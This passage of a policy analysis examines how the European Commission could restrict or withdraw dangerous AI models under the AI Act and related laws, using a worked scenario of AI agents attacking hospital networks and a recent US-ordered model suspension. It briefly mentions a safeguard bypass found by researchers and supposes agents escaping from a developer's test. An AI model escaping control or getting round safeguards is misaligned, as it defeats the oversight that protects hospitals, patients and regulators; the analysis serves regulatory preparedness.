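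There was also evidence for a prima facie finding of an infringement. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, although Grok was part of X's service or a related system. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission could have checked these reports in the first days of January.

The Commission might not have needed new proceedings to act on the sexualised images. It had been investigating X's measures against illegal content since December 2023, and had asked X about Grok in September 2025. It could have argued that the images fell within the existing case and ordered X to switch off Grok's editing function while the images were still spreading. By 26 January, X's own restrictions had made urgency harder to show.

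In her article of 3 December, Vergnolle mentions no interim measures and treats the outcome of the investigation as open. She sees the case as a test of the Act because it concerns child sexual abuse images, and there is little doubt that these are illegal. She also notes that the US government is pressing the EU to enforce the Act less strictly.

#### The earlier case against X

The Commission's earlier case against X took even longer, with a two-year investigation before it fined the company €120 million in December 2025 (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in court.

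MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act. That was about 31 months after the investigation began, and X still had to carry out the plan. The case concerned matters such as misleading blue checkmarks and researchers' access to data, which were less urgent than the images from Grok.

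## Making an order take effect

The European Commission has no access to a provider's servers, so an order works only if the provider and its business partners carry it out. How well they can do so depends on how customers get the model. A provider can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers within hours, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the provider has published the model's weights, people can keep using their copies for years, even if the provider complies fully with the order.

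### Models on the provider's own servers

A provider that hosts its own model receives every customer request, so it can refuse requests from certain customers or for a certain version or function.

To stop supply in the EU, the provider can use billing addresses, company registrations, phone numbers and IP addresses to identify EU accounts and close them. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, which showed that a provider can stop supply in a single country. Some users will hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), but a hospital or bank with an EU billing address is unlikely to.

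Products from outside the EU that use the model are harder to deal with. A US software company may use the developer's API through an American account and sell its product to European firms. The order should specify whether the developer must also stop supplying the model for such products. If the developer forbids their sale in the EU and the software company still sells them there, that company may become the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. The Commission could then send it a separate order.

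Removing a single version is simpler. API customers name the model in each request, so the provider can return an error for one name and leave the others working. But the same model can have several names. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, with fewer safeguards on Mythos 5. An order that named only Fable 5 might have left the less protected version available. The Commission should therefore identify the underlying model and list the product names as examples.

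The provider can also disable a function, such as autonomous tool use, which lets a model run programs or open websites without a person approving each step. The provider can easily switch off tools that run on its own servers. But many customers run the tools themselves. The model writes a command, and the customer's software carries it out and sends back the result. The provider can reject requests that use its official format for tools, but a customer can ask the model to write the same command as ordinary text. To prevent this, the provider would need a filter that recognises the dangerous activity regardless of the command's format.

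Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the filter blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. An order that requires a filter should therefore specify how many dangerous requests the filter must stop and how the provider will handle complaints from legitimate users.

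Finally, the provider can limit access to vetted users. From the start, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. A provider that already has a list of vetted users can close the model to everyone else on the same day. Otherwise, it would first have to check its customers, so it might have to suspend most of them and readmit them gradually.

### Models sold through cloud companies

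Many businesses buy access to a model from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Google or Microsoft. The Commission would still address the order to the model's provider, because Article 93 does not allow requests to resellers. The provider would then have to get each cloud company to stop supplying the model.

Anthropic did this on 12 June 2026. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces a notice in which AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". GitHub, which offers models from several developers in its programming assistant Copilot, also had to suspend Fable 5 there the same day, but kept the other Claude models (GitHub, 2026).

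If a cloud company were slow to act, the Commission could not fine it under Article 101, which covers only model providers. The provider would have to rely on its contract with the cloud company. These contracts can give a provider considerable influence. For example, AWS (2026) announced that Anthropic's rules on data retention, safety reviews and access apply wherever Fable 5.1, a later model, is offered. The Commission could require the provider to use all its contractual rights and to report when each cloud company has cut off access.

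The order should also define the affected customers by where they are, not where the data centre is. When Fable 5 launched, AWS offered it on its Bedrock service from data centres in Virginia and Stockholm (AWS, 2026). Switching it off in Stockholm alone might not have stopped a French company from using it through the Virginia data centre. It could also have cut off a customer outside the EU who used the Stockholm one.

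### Models with published weights

A provider can delete its model's weights from its own page on a host such as Hugging Face, which stops new downloads from that page almost immediately. But other users may already have uploaded copies, compressed versions or fine-tuned versions under their own names. The provider can ask the host to remove these too, though it may have no legal right to insist if it released the model under a permissive licence that allows anyone to redistribute it.

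Some hosts are outside the EU and may ignore the request. With torrents, users exchange files directly between their computers, so there is no central host to ask. In March 2023, someone shared the weights of Meta's first Llama model as a torrent, although Meta had offered them only to approved researchers. Meta tried to have copies taken down, but the weights continued to circulate.

The provider usually does not know who has a copy of the model. Criminals can keep using their copies, and so can companies that sell access to the model from their own servers. An order under Article 93 does not bind those companies, because the original developer remains the provider. Authorities would have to act against the AI systems built on the copies, one system at a time.

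An order to "recall" such a model would promise more than the provider could deliver. The Commission could instead require it to:

- delete its download pages and ask other hosts to remove copies
- publish a warning that describes the fault
- contact the commercial users it knows about
- release a corrected version, if it can fix the fault

A corrected version would help a hospital that wants to use the model safely, but it would not stop criminals from using the old one. Stopping downloads is most useful in the first hours after publication, before many people have a copy.

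### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented rapid withdrawal of a leading model resulted from a US order. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, from accessing either model. The Commerce Department imposed the controls, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

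The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The Commission could avoid this problem, since its powers concern supply on the EU market and providers usually know their customers' countries. A German citizen living in Boston would not be affected. But the same problem could arise if the Commission exempted hospitals and the provider had no list of them. Before drafting the order, the AI Office should ask the provider which groups of customers it can separate.

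| Event | Brussels time | Time since the order arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic receives the order | 12 June, 11:21 pm | – |
| AWS says Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 13 June, 3:26 am | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| One API customer loses access | 13 June, 3:59 am | 4 hours 38 minutes |
| US government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations | 26 June | 14 days |
| US government lifts the controls | 30 June | 18 days |
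| Anthropic restores access | 1 July | 19 days |

The time of the order comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The time access ended comes from the software developer Willison (2026), who ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until he received an error. His log covers a single account, so other customers may have lost access earlier or later. The AI Office could use the same method to check whether an order has taken effect, with test accounts in several member states and at each cloud company.

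#### What customers lost

9to5Mac reports that users with open Fable 5 sessions received an error, while new sessions in Anthropic's own apps ran on Opus 4.8 or another model the user had chosen. API requests for Fable 5 failed until customers changed their software. A reviewer at the technology site ServeTheHome had to stop a programming project because the older models were much less accurate at it. The European Games Developer Federation (EGDF) complained that European studios had suddenly lost models they used for prototyping, translation and testing.

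These losses probably understate the harm that withdrawing an established model would cause. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it, and those who did could return to the model they had used the week before. Access also ended early on a Saturday morning in Europe, when most offices were closed. The case shows that a provider and its cloud partners can stop supplying a model within hours, but it offers little evidence of what would happen if a hospital lost a model it had used for a year.

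It also shows that access may not return quickly even when the technology allows it. Anthropic restored the models on its own services first and could only say that the cloud companies would follow as quickly as possible, so customers who bought access through those companies might have waited longer.

### Customers who depend on the model

If the developer in the earlier example switched off its API, doctors would have to read complete patient records instead of the tool's summaries, which would take time and could delay treatment. The medical software company would have to test another model before using it, because the same instructions can produce different answers from different models. If the tool is a medical device, a major change might also require a new assessment under medical device law.

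Automatically sending the hospitals' requests to an older model would keep the tool running, but doctors might not notice that its summaries had become less reliable. For medical uses, an error message is safer until someone has tested the older model.

A public body may need a contract with another supplier, and EU procurement law allows it to skip the normal tender only in cases of extreme urgency that it could not have foreseen. Banks should be better prepared, since EU law requires them to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports an important function. An interviewee in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* says that regulators in finance and energy worry about reliance on a few providers, especially if these are all American, but that most European businesses choose a provider for its performance and price.

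According to Fortune (2026), the June suspension unsettled European companies because a foreign government could cut off AI systems they used every day "with no warning and no appeal". An EU order could cause the same disruption, although the provider would normally have a chance to comment first. Article 94 does not give the provider's customers a right to comment, so the AI Office should contact the most important ones itself or ask the provider to do so.

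#### Reducing the harm

Providers regularly withdraw old models without causing an emergency. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) gave about a month's notice that it would remove several models from Copilot, suggested a replacement for each and let some subscribers keep one of them for longer. In *Claude Fable 5*, AWS promises customers at least six months' notice before it retires the model. An emergency order cannot give everyone this much time, but it can give some customers longer than others.

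In the earlier example of criminals who use the developer's model to break into company networks, the Commission could require the developer to:

1. stop accepting new customers and switch off autonomous tool use on the first day
2. suspend existing customers whose identity it cannot confirm within three days
3. end supply to ordinary businesses after two weeks
4. end supply to hospitals and emergency services after 60 days, unless it has solved the problem by then

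The first two steps would remove most of the danger, while the hospitals would have two months to test another model. This works because the hospitals are not the source of the danger. If the model had instead started to suggest dangerous drug doses, the order would have to be reversed, because the hospitals would need to stop using it at once, while a marketing company could safely continue.

### If the provider refuses

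#### Fines under Article 101

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request under Article 93 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €40 million could in theory be fined €15 million, more than a third of its turnover, but the fine must be proportionate. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made.

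Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The response can be up to 50 pages, excluding annexes that only contain evidence (European Commission). If the Commission sends its findings on Monday, 1 March 2027, it cannot fine the provider before 23 March. The model could remain on the market throughout, since a fine punishes the provider for refusing an order but does not carry the order out.

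For a large company, refusing might be cheaper than complying. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. If the model brought in €3 billion a year in EU sales, the maximum fine would equal less than three months of those sales. But the provider would also have to consider damage to its reputation, claims from victims and a possible further fine if it continued to refuse.

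The provider cannot escape a fine by waiting. The five-year limitation period starts only once the refusal ends, and it pauses while the Commission's decision is before the EU courts.

Collecting a fine could be difficult if a foreign provider has no assets in the EU. Courts in the member states can enforce it against a bank account in Dublin, for example, but US courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. The large American providers have offices and customers in Europe, so this is a greater problem with smaller companies that sell only online.

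#### Daily penalties

As with interim measures, the Commission has no clear power to make a model provider pay for each day it ignores a request.

The Digital Omnibus makes it hard to argue that the AI Office has an implied power to impose daily penalties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists seven situations in which the Office can impose such penalties on companies responsible for AI systems, including failure to comply with a recall. The legislators evidently knew how to create this power, but they created it only for systems and left Article 101, which covers models, unchanged.

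#### Blocking a foreign model

The AI Act does not expressly allow the Commission to block a model whose provider refuses to withdraw it. Article 93 does not cover orders to internet providers, app stores or payment companies. Article 94 gives model providers the hearing rights in Regulation 2019/1020, but does not give the Commission that regulation's powers to restrict access to websites.

Those powers do apply to AI systems, so as a last resort the AI Office could require other companies to restrict access to the "online interface" through which the developer offers its chatbot. The version of the regulation on EUR-Lex (2024) defines an online interface as software, including a website or app, that gives end users access to a company's products. The AI Office could therefore have the chatbot's website blocked, but business customers might still be able to reach the model through the API.

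EU governments could also impose sanctions, as they did to ban Russia Today in 2022. But sanctions are a foreign policy measure that every member state must agree to. They would be a realistic option against a company controlled by a hostile government, but much less so against one from an allied country.

#### Court action

Under Article 278 TFEU, challenging an order in the EU courts does not automatically suspend it. The provider must comply unless a court grants a separate request for suspension.

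### Political pressure from the United States

The US government has repeatedly opposed the way the EU regulates American technology companies. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December 2025, the State Department imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, the former Commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act. In 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, and the Justice Department supported X in court.

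The June suspension showed that the United States could also retaliate against an EU order by cutting off European access to American models. The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, described the suspension in *Dependence Day?* (2026) as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. European governments may hesitate to support an EU order if they fear losing access to several models in return.

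These risks are a reason to choose the first case carefully, but they do not justify leaving the powers unused. If Chloé Touzet of SaferAI is right that the first months of enforcement will set the tone for years, waiting is risky too. A small, early restriction would show whether a provider can separate its EU customers from others and how quickly cloud companies respond. It would also give the EU courts a chance to settle disputed questions before an emergency.

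In June 2026, the US government had a model withdrawn within hours without giving the provider specific details of its concern. That would make it harder for the US to object in principle to an EU order. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An EU order with reasons, test results and a hearing could meet that standard.

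But Anthropic also objected that a single narrow way around a model's safeguards did not justify a recall, and that the same standard would stop almost all new releases by leading developers. A provider could make this argument against the Commission too. A first order that temporarily disabled one function, supported by tests the provider could repeat, would be much easier to defend than one that withdrew a whole model based on a disputed report.

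## How long each route takes: a worked emergency

Suppose that on Monday 11 January 2027, AI agents disrupt hospital networks in Austria, Germany and Italy. The agents run on a model that an American developer sells through its API, and the attackers have rented access under false names. A social network with 60 million monthly users in the EU has built the same model into its assistant, and some of the agents run through free accounts there. The Commission designated the network as a very large platform years ago. A German medical software company also uses the model in a tool that summarises patient records, and this tool is working normally.

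The model carries systemic risk and came onto the EU market in March 2026, so the developer's duties already apply and the Commission can enforce them. In the autumn, the developer sent the Commission its safety documents, which contained no tests of whether the model could attack a network on its own. The Commission can therefore make a prima facie finding of infringement on the first morning.

### Counting the days

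Article 12 of the Implementing Regulation refers to *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971), the EU's general law on time limits, but changes when a period starts. Under Article 12, a period starts on the next working day after the event, whereas the 1971 regulation starts it the day after the event, even if that day is a Saturday.

If the Commission sends preliminary findings on Friday 15 January, the developer's 21 days to reply start on Monday 18 January and end on Sunday 7 February. A period of days that ends on a Sunday continues until the end of Monday, so the developer has until 8 February. Under the 1971 rule alone, it would have had until 5 February.

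Both rules give the same result for periods in working days. If the Commission asks for comments on Monday 11 January, the ten working days start on Tuesday 12 January and end on Monday 25 January. Monday 18 January is a public holiday in the United States, but it still counts as a working day because the 1971 regulation excludes only the holidays of the member state or EU institution where the action takes place. The dates below assume that the EU institutions have no holiday between 11 January and 16 March.

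If an order adopted on a Friday gives the developer "one day" to cut off supply, that day starts on Monday under Article 12, and the model stays available all weekend. The 1971 regulation's weekend extensions do not apply when an act names a date for an action, so the order should require the developer to act "on Saturday 16 January", which gives it until midnight.

Article 12 covers time limits under the AI Act, so the 1971 rules apply unchanged to the Digital Services Act.

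### Fixed periods and estimates

Four fixed periods affect the case:

- at least 10 working days for a hearing before an order under the AI Act, unless urgency makes a hearing impossible
- at least 21 days for a reply before a fine on the developer
- at most 48 hours for the vote of the European Board for Digital Services
- at most 15 working days for a company to correct an AI system under Article 79

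Only the hearing and the reply period force an authority to wait. The other two are upper limits, so the Board and the national authority can act sooner.

For the remaining steps the law sets no deadline, and the dates rest on these estimates:

- **Commission approval: three days, from Wednesday to Friday.** This rests on the normal minimum of 48 hours for a fast-track consultation, followed by an extraordinary meeting or an urgent written procedure.
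- **Evaluation: five weeks.** This allows one week to consult the AI Board in writing, one week for the developer to provide access and three weeks of testing. It assumes that the AI Office repeats only the most important tests and appoints members of the scientific panel directly. The Commission has announced no completed evaluation that could confirm the figure.
- **Structured dialogue: two days.** The AI Office can set this limit itself.
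- **Checking a changed model: four weeks.** In the WhatsApp case, the Commission needed at least that long to send new objections after Meta changed its policy.
- **A national order: two days.** The Italian data protection authority needed two days in the DeepSeek case.

These estimates assume that the Commission treats the case as an emergency from the first hour. After the incidents of 2026, it took about 14 weeks to send its detailed questions. At that pace, it would send such questions in this case around 19 April.

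### An order against the model

#### Restriction or withdrawal

The European Commission's current text of Article 93 contains no waiting period. If the Commission skips the hearing because of urgency and relies on the wider reading of clause (c), it can lawfully request a restriction on 11 January.

In practice, it would first need to know which accounts the agents used. The AI Office could send an information request on Monday, with a reply due by the end of Tuesday. If consultation inside the Commission began on Wednesday morning, the College could adopt the request on Friday 15 January. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 suggests the developer could carry it out within hours.

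With an ordinary hearing, the earliest date for the order is 26 January, assuming the Commission sends its grounds on the day of the attack. If it waits for the developer's answers and sends the grounds on Wednesday 13 January, the hearing ends on 27 January and the order can follow on 28 January.

The developer might claim that the hospitals' records are unreliable and that another company's model caused the damage. The Commission could then decide to wait for its own tests. If the AI Office had started the evaluation on 11 January, the estimated dates would be:

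1. By Monday 18 January, the AI Board replies, and the Commission requests access to the model within five working days.
2. On Monday 25 January, the deadline for access expires.
3. From 26 January to 15 February, experts test the model for 15 working days.
4. On Tuesday 16 February, the Commission sends the developer its new grounds.
5. On Tuesday 2 March, the ten working days for comments end.
6. On Wednesday 3 March, the Commission adopts the request.

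The hearing is the only step in this sequence with a fixed minimum length. The developer's objections delay the order only if the Commission chooses to wait for the evaluation. It could instead adopt a temporary restriction on 15 January and consider the objections afterwards.

If the developer ignored the January request, the Commission could send preliminary findings on Monday 18 January. The 21 days would start on Tuesday and end on Monday 8 February, so the earliest date for a fine would be 9 February.

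#### Mitigation and commitments

A request for mitigation under clause (b) always requires an evaluation. On the same estimates, the Commission could adopt the request on 19 February without a hearing, or on 3 March with one. If the developer refused access, the evaluation might never take place. The Commission could send preliminary findings on 26 January, the day after the deadline, and impose a fine from 17 February. But it would still have no test results, so it would have to use a restriction instead.

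A binding commitment could be much faster. If the developer offered on Wednesday to close the attackers' accounts and check the identity of new customers, the Commission could make the offer binding on 15 January. But the Commission cannot use this route if the developer offers nothing.

#### Interim measures

The dates for an interim measure are the same as for a restriction: 11 January in law, about 15 January in practice and 26 January after an ordinary hearing. The European Commission gives no separate hearing period in Article 5(3), so the general rule applies.

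A developer could delay the measure by releasing a changed version on 25 January, the last day of its hearing. If the Commission took four weeks to check this version, it would send new grounds on 22 February. The second hearing would end on 8 March, and the order could follow on 9 March. Wording the order to cover such versions would avoid this delay.

An interim measure is therefore no faster than a request under Article 93. But it gives the Commission a second legal basis, which would be useful if a court adopted the narrower reading of Article 93 and required an evaluation before a withdrawal.

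### Orders against the products

#### The social network's assistant

The AI Office must notify the national authorities before it restricts the assistant, but this does not delay the order. The Office could legally issue the order on 11 January. In practice, it could do so on about 15 January, or on 26 January after a hearing.

The legal basis for an order is less secure than these dates suggest. The AI Office can use the measures in Article 16(3) of Regulation 2019/1020. However, Article 16(1), in the version on EUR-Lex, links those measures to a breach of product law or a danger to the health or safety of "users". The patients in this case do not use the assistant, and running an agent for a criminal does not in itself breach the few AI Act rules that apply to systems in January 2027. The network could therefore argue that the AI Office has no ground for an order.

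If the network ignored a valid order, the AI Office could impose a daily penalty. Suppose the order of 26 January requires action by 28 January. The AI Office could announce a penalty on Friday 29 January, hear the network from 1 to 12 February and impose the penalty on Monday 15 February. It could avoid this second hearing by asking for comments on the order and the penalty at the same time.

#### The hospital tool

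The German authority has no reason to ban a tool that works normally. But if it found on 11 January that the attackers' agents could enter hospital networks through the tool, it could use the rules for products that present a serious risk. It could legally act the same day, but in practice it would need until about 13 January.

The authority could also warn Austria and Italy before adopting its order. Under Article 20 of Regulation 2019/1020, it must immediately notify the Commission even of a measure it only "intends to take", if the reasons or effects extend beyond Germany. The Italian authority could ask the German one under Article 23 to act against the company. The German authority would have to respond without delay, though it could refuse in some cases, for example if the request contained too little information. Austria could not make such a request if it still had no authority, as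 in November 2026.

The Commission should not rely on the AI Act's own notification rule, Article 73 (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*), to hear of the attack. That rule requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of serious incidents, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the high-risk requirements do not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

Under the ordinary procedure in Article 79, the authority would have to find a breach of the AI Act. It could hear the company until 25 January and, on 26 January, order it to correct the tool. If it allowed the full 15 working days, the company would have until 16 February to comply. If the company did nothing, the ban would follow on 17 February. Other states would have three months to object, until 17 May, or until 18 May where Whit Monday (17 May) is a public holiday. After an objection, the Commission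 would have to decide by 17 August.

### A crisis decision

An attack on hospitals in three countries would very probably count as a serious threat to public health. Prighter's *Article 36* contains no deadline for the Board's recommendation, but the Board's voting rules give it 48 hours from the Commission's request. Under the 1971 regulation, the hour in which a request arrives does not count, so if the Commission asks at 3:20 pm on Monday, the period runs from 4 pm that day to 4 pm on Wednesday 13 January.

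The Commission could adopt the decision on Thursday 14 January if it prepares the draft while the Board votes. It could act on 11 January if the Board voted at once. No fixed hearing period applies, so a short consultation of the network would not change the date.

The timing would be less certain if the attack came on a Friday. Under the 1971 regulation, any period of two days or more must include at least two working days. A member state might argue that this also applies to a 48-hour period, so that the Board could vote the following week.

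The network could resist by choosing a weak measure, such as a warning to users. Suppose the decision gives it until 18 January to act and until 20 January to report. If the Commission then took a week to consult the Board and approve a new decision, it could order the network on 27 January to review the measure. The one-week figure is an estimate, as there is no precedent.

### The dates compared

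| Route | Earliest in law | Earliest in practice (estimate) | With the ordinary hearing | If the company resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction or withdrawal of the model | 11 January | 15 January | 26 January | 3 March, after an evaluation (estimate) |
| Mitigation of the model's risk | No fixed date, because an evaluation must come first | 19 February | 3 March (estimate) | No date if the developer refuses access |
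| Binding commitment by the developer | 11 January | 15 January | Not needed | Not available |
| Interim measure against the model | 11 January | 15 January | 26 January | 9 March, after a change to the model (estimate) |
| AI Office order against the assistant | 11 January | 15 January | 26 January | 26 January, with daily penalties from 15 February |
| National order against the hospital tool | 11 January | 13 January | 26 January | Ban on 17 February |
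| Crisis decision addressed to the social network | 11 January | 14 January | No fixed hearing period | Review of the measures on 27 January (estimate) |

A court action would change these dates only if the court suspended the order.

The table compares only the speed of the measures. The crisis decision is slightly faster than a restriction of the model, but it would affect only the agents on the social network and leave the attackers' API accounts working. A national order could come first, but it would take a useful tool away from hospitals without stopping the attack. The restriction of 15 January is the first measure that would address the main problem.

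### A recommended sequence

The Commission should start several routes on the first day, because most of them need the same evidence.

1. **Monday 11 January:** The AI Office asks the developer to close the attackers' accounts voluntarily, which could help within minutes. It sends an information request, opens a structured dialogue that ends on Wednesday, and starts consulting the AI Board on an evaluation. It also orders the social network to keep its records of the assistant. The Commission asks the European Board for Digital Services for a recommendation.
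2. **Wednesday 13 January:** The developer receives a draft of the restriction and has 48 hours to comment. The Commission departments comment in the same 48 hours.
3. **Thursday 14 January:** The Commission adopts the crisis decision.
4. **Friday 15 January:** The Commission restricts the model, based on both Article 93 and Article 5(3). The developer must close the accounts used in the attack and switch off autonomous tool use for customers whose identity it cannot confirm. The order ends on 16 March, after 60 days.
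5. **Monday 18 January:** A full hearing of ten working days begins. It ends on 29 January, and the Commission then promptly reviews the restriction.
6. **Wednesday 3 March:** If the evaluation confirms the risk, the Commission requests mitigation. It can lift the restriction once the developer has complied.

The German authority should examine the hospital tool during this time but leave it on the market unless it finds a danger. The restriction does not affect the tool, because the developer knows who the medical software company is.

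If the developer makes an adequate offer by Wednesday, the College can make it binding on Friday in place of the restriction. Proceedings for a fine should wait until the interim measure is in force, because Article 5(3) applies only before those proceedings open.

#### Limits on parallel action

The crisis decision and an AI Office order could conflict, since both would concern the assistant and the AI Office could prescribe measures that the crisis decision leaves to the social network. The AI Office should therefore prepare an order but adopt it only if the network's choice is inadequate and the assistant either breaches the AI Act or endangers its users. Adopting a prepared order could be faster than asking the network to review its measures.

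The network could also object that the Digital Services Act should come first, but this should not block an order. Although recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus calls the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing such assistants, it leaves the AI Office's powers to investigate breaches intact.

Under the same recital, the Commission needs the company's consent to use information from a case under one of the two laws in a case under the other. It should therefore ask the social network for its records twice, once under each law. The Commission does not need consent to use information about AI systems in a case about the model, because Article 75a requires only that the information be used for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole.

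The authorities must also take account of earlier fines for the same conduct. This matters little in the first week but could reduce a later fine.

### If the weights are public

If the developer had published the model's weights in March 2026, the dates for restricting it would be the same. But the order would not reach copies that the attackers, the social network and the medical software company had already downloaded.

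A withdrawal would be harder to justify in this case, because stopping new downloads after ten months would not end the attack. The Commission could still require the developer to close any API accounts that the attackers use.

The crisis decision would matter more because the developer could no longer switch off the network's assistant. The national authority's powers would also matter more if the tool ran on a downloaded copy.

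An evaluation would be quicker because the AI Office could download the weights itself, saving the week allowed for access. The developer could not block the tests by refusing to cooperate. Testing could run from 19 January to 8 February. The Commission could send its grounds on 9 February, end the hearing on 23 February and request mitigation on 24 February.

### If the model was still in testing

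Suppose instead that the agents escaped from a test of a model the developer had never supplied to anyone. The social network and the hospital tool could not be using it, so there would be no product to restrict.

The Commission might still send the developer an order on 15 January, but a court might well annul it, because little in the text of the AI Act supports applying the Act to escaped models. The Commission would have a much better case for acting on the original dates if customers in the EU already used another version from the same pre-training run, or if the developer's staff in the EU used the model for their work.

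A crisis decision could still help if the agents used a very large platform in another way. If they coordinated the attack through posts on the social network, much as OpenAI's agents used the wiki in Graz, the Commission could require the network to act against those posts, starting on 14 January.

If the developer later released the model, the Commission could act from that day. After a release on Monday 1 March, it could send its grounds at once, end the hearing on 15 March and order a restriction on 16 March. If the danger was still urgent, it could act on 1 March.

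| Route | Original case | Public weights | Model still in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction or interim measure | 15 January | 15 January, but existing copies keep working | No secure legal basis before release |
| Mitigation after a hearing | 3 March | 24 February | No secure legal basis before release |
| Order against the assistant | 15 January | 15 January | No assistant uses the model |
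| Order against the hospital tool | 13 January | 13 January | The tool does not use the model |
| Crisis decision | 14 January | 14 January | 14 January, if a very large platform contributes in another way |

All dates in this table are estimates.

### Two laws with express emergency powers

In the worked case, the Commission can act quickly against the model only by relying on disputed readings of the law. Two EU product laws give the Commission express emergency powers, and legislators could draw on them to write a clearer rule for AI models.

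#### The General Product Safety Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/988 protects consumers from dangerous products and has applied since 13 December 2024 (European Union, consolidated text, 2026). Under Article 28, "Union action against products presenting a serious risk" (Lexaris, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988*, 2023, table of contents), the Commission can adopt EU-wide measures if national authorities disagree about how to deal with a serious risk and only EU-level action can remove it. The article does not require an infringement.

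The regulation also provides for an urgency procedure. Under the EU's general rules on committees, the Commission can adopt a measure that applies immediately, but must submit it to a committee of member state representatives within 14 days. If the committee rejects the measure, the Commission must repeal it. Otherwise it lasts at most six months, unless the law in question sets a different limit. A measure adopted on 15 January 2027 would go to the committee by 29 January and end by 15 July.

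Article 28 would not resolve this emergency, because the threat is to hospitals and their patients, not to consumers who use a dangerous product.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 sets cybersecurity rules for software and connected devices. Its Article 56 applies from 11 December 2027 (Hannes Snellman's *Art. 56 CRA*), eleven months too late for the worked case.

The text in Prighter's *Article 56* allows the Commission to have a product withdrawn or recalled across the EU only if the circumstances justify immediate intervention, the Commission has sufficient reason to believe that the product still breaches the rules, and national authorities have taken no effective measures. Before acting, the Commission must evaluate the product, consult the member states and the company concerned, and submit its draft to a committee.

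This would take longer than a request under Article 93. If the evaluation lasted until 15 February and the consultation took another week, the Commission could submit its draft on 22 February. Committees normally meet at least 14 days after receiving a draft, so the earliest meeting would be about 9 March. Only the 14-day period is a legal requirement, and the committee's chair can shorten it in justified cases.

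#### What a faster power over models could contain

On paper, Article 93 is already as fast as either law, because the Commission can act without a committee's approval. A new power would save time mainly by removing the legal doubts that might make the Commission wait for an evaluation or an ordinary hearing. Legislators would have to put the power in the AI Act itself, since the dispute over Article 5(3) shows the weakness of creating such a power in an implementing regulation.

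The General Product Safety Regulation is the better template for the conditions. A test based on serious risk would also cover a dangerous model whose developer had broken no rule. The Commission could act immediately and submit the measure to a committee afterwards, which would give member states some control without delaying the order. Under Article 43 of that regulation, a restriction or recall does not affect the assessment of the company's liability. A similar rule might make a developer less likely to fight a temporary order, because it would have less reason to fear that victims would use the order against it in court.

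The Cyber Resilience Act has useful rules on carrying out an order. Companies must cooperate with ENISA when the Commission asks the agency for an analysis, and member states must implement the Commission's measures without delay. For models, legislators could extend the member states' duty to orders against cloud companies and hosts of published weights, which Article 93 does not cover. But they should not copy the condition that national authorities must first have failed to act, because those authorities have no power over models.

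The two laws also differ on how long a measure lasts. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission's special powers last as long as the exceptional situation, unless the company makes the product comply with the rules. The urgency procedure's six-month limit would suit models better, because a developer may have replaced the dangerous version by then, and the Commission would have to justify any further restriction with new evidence.
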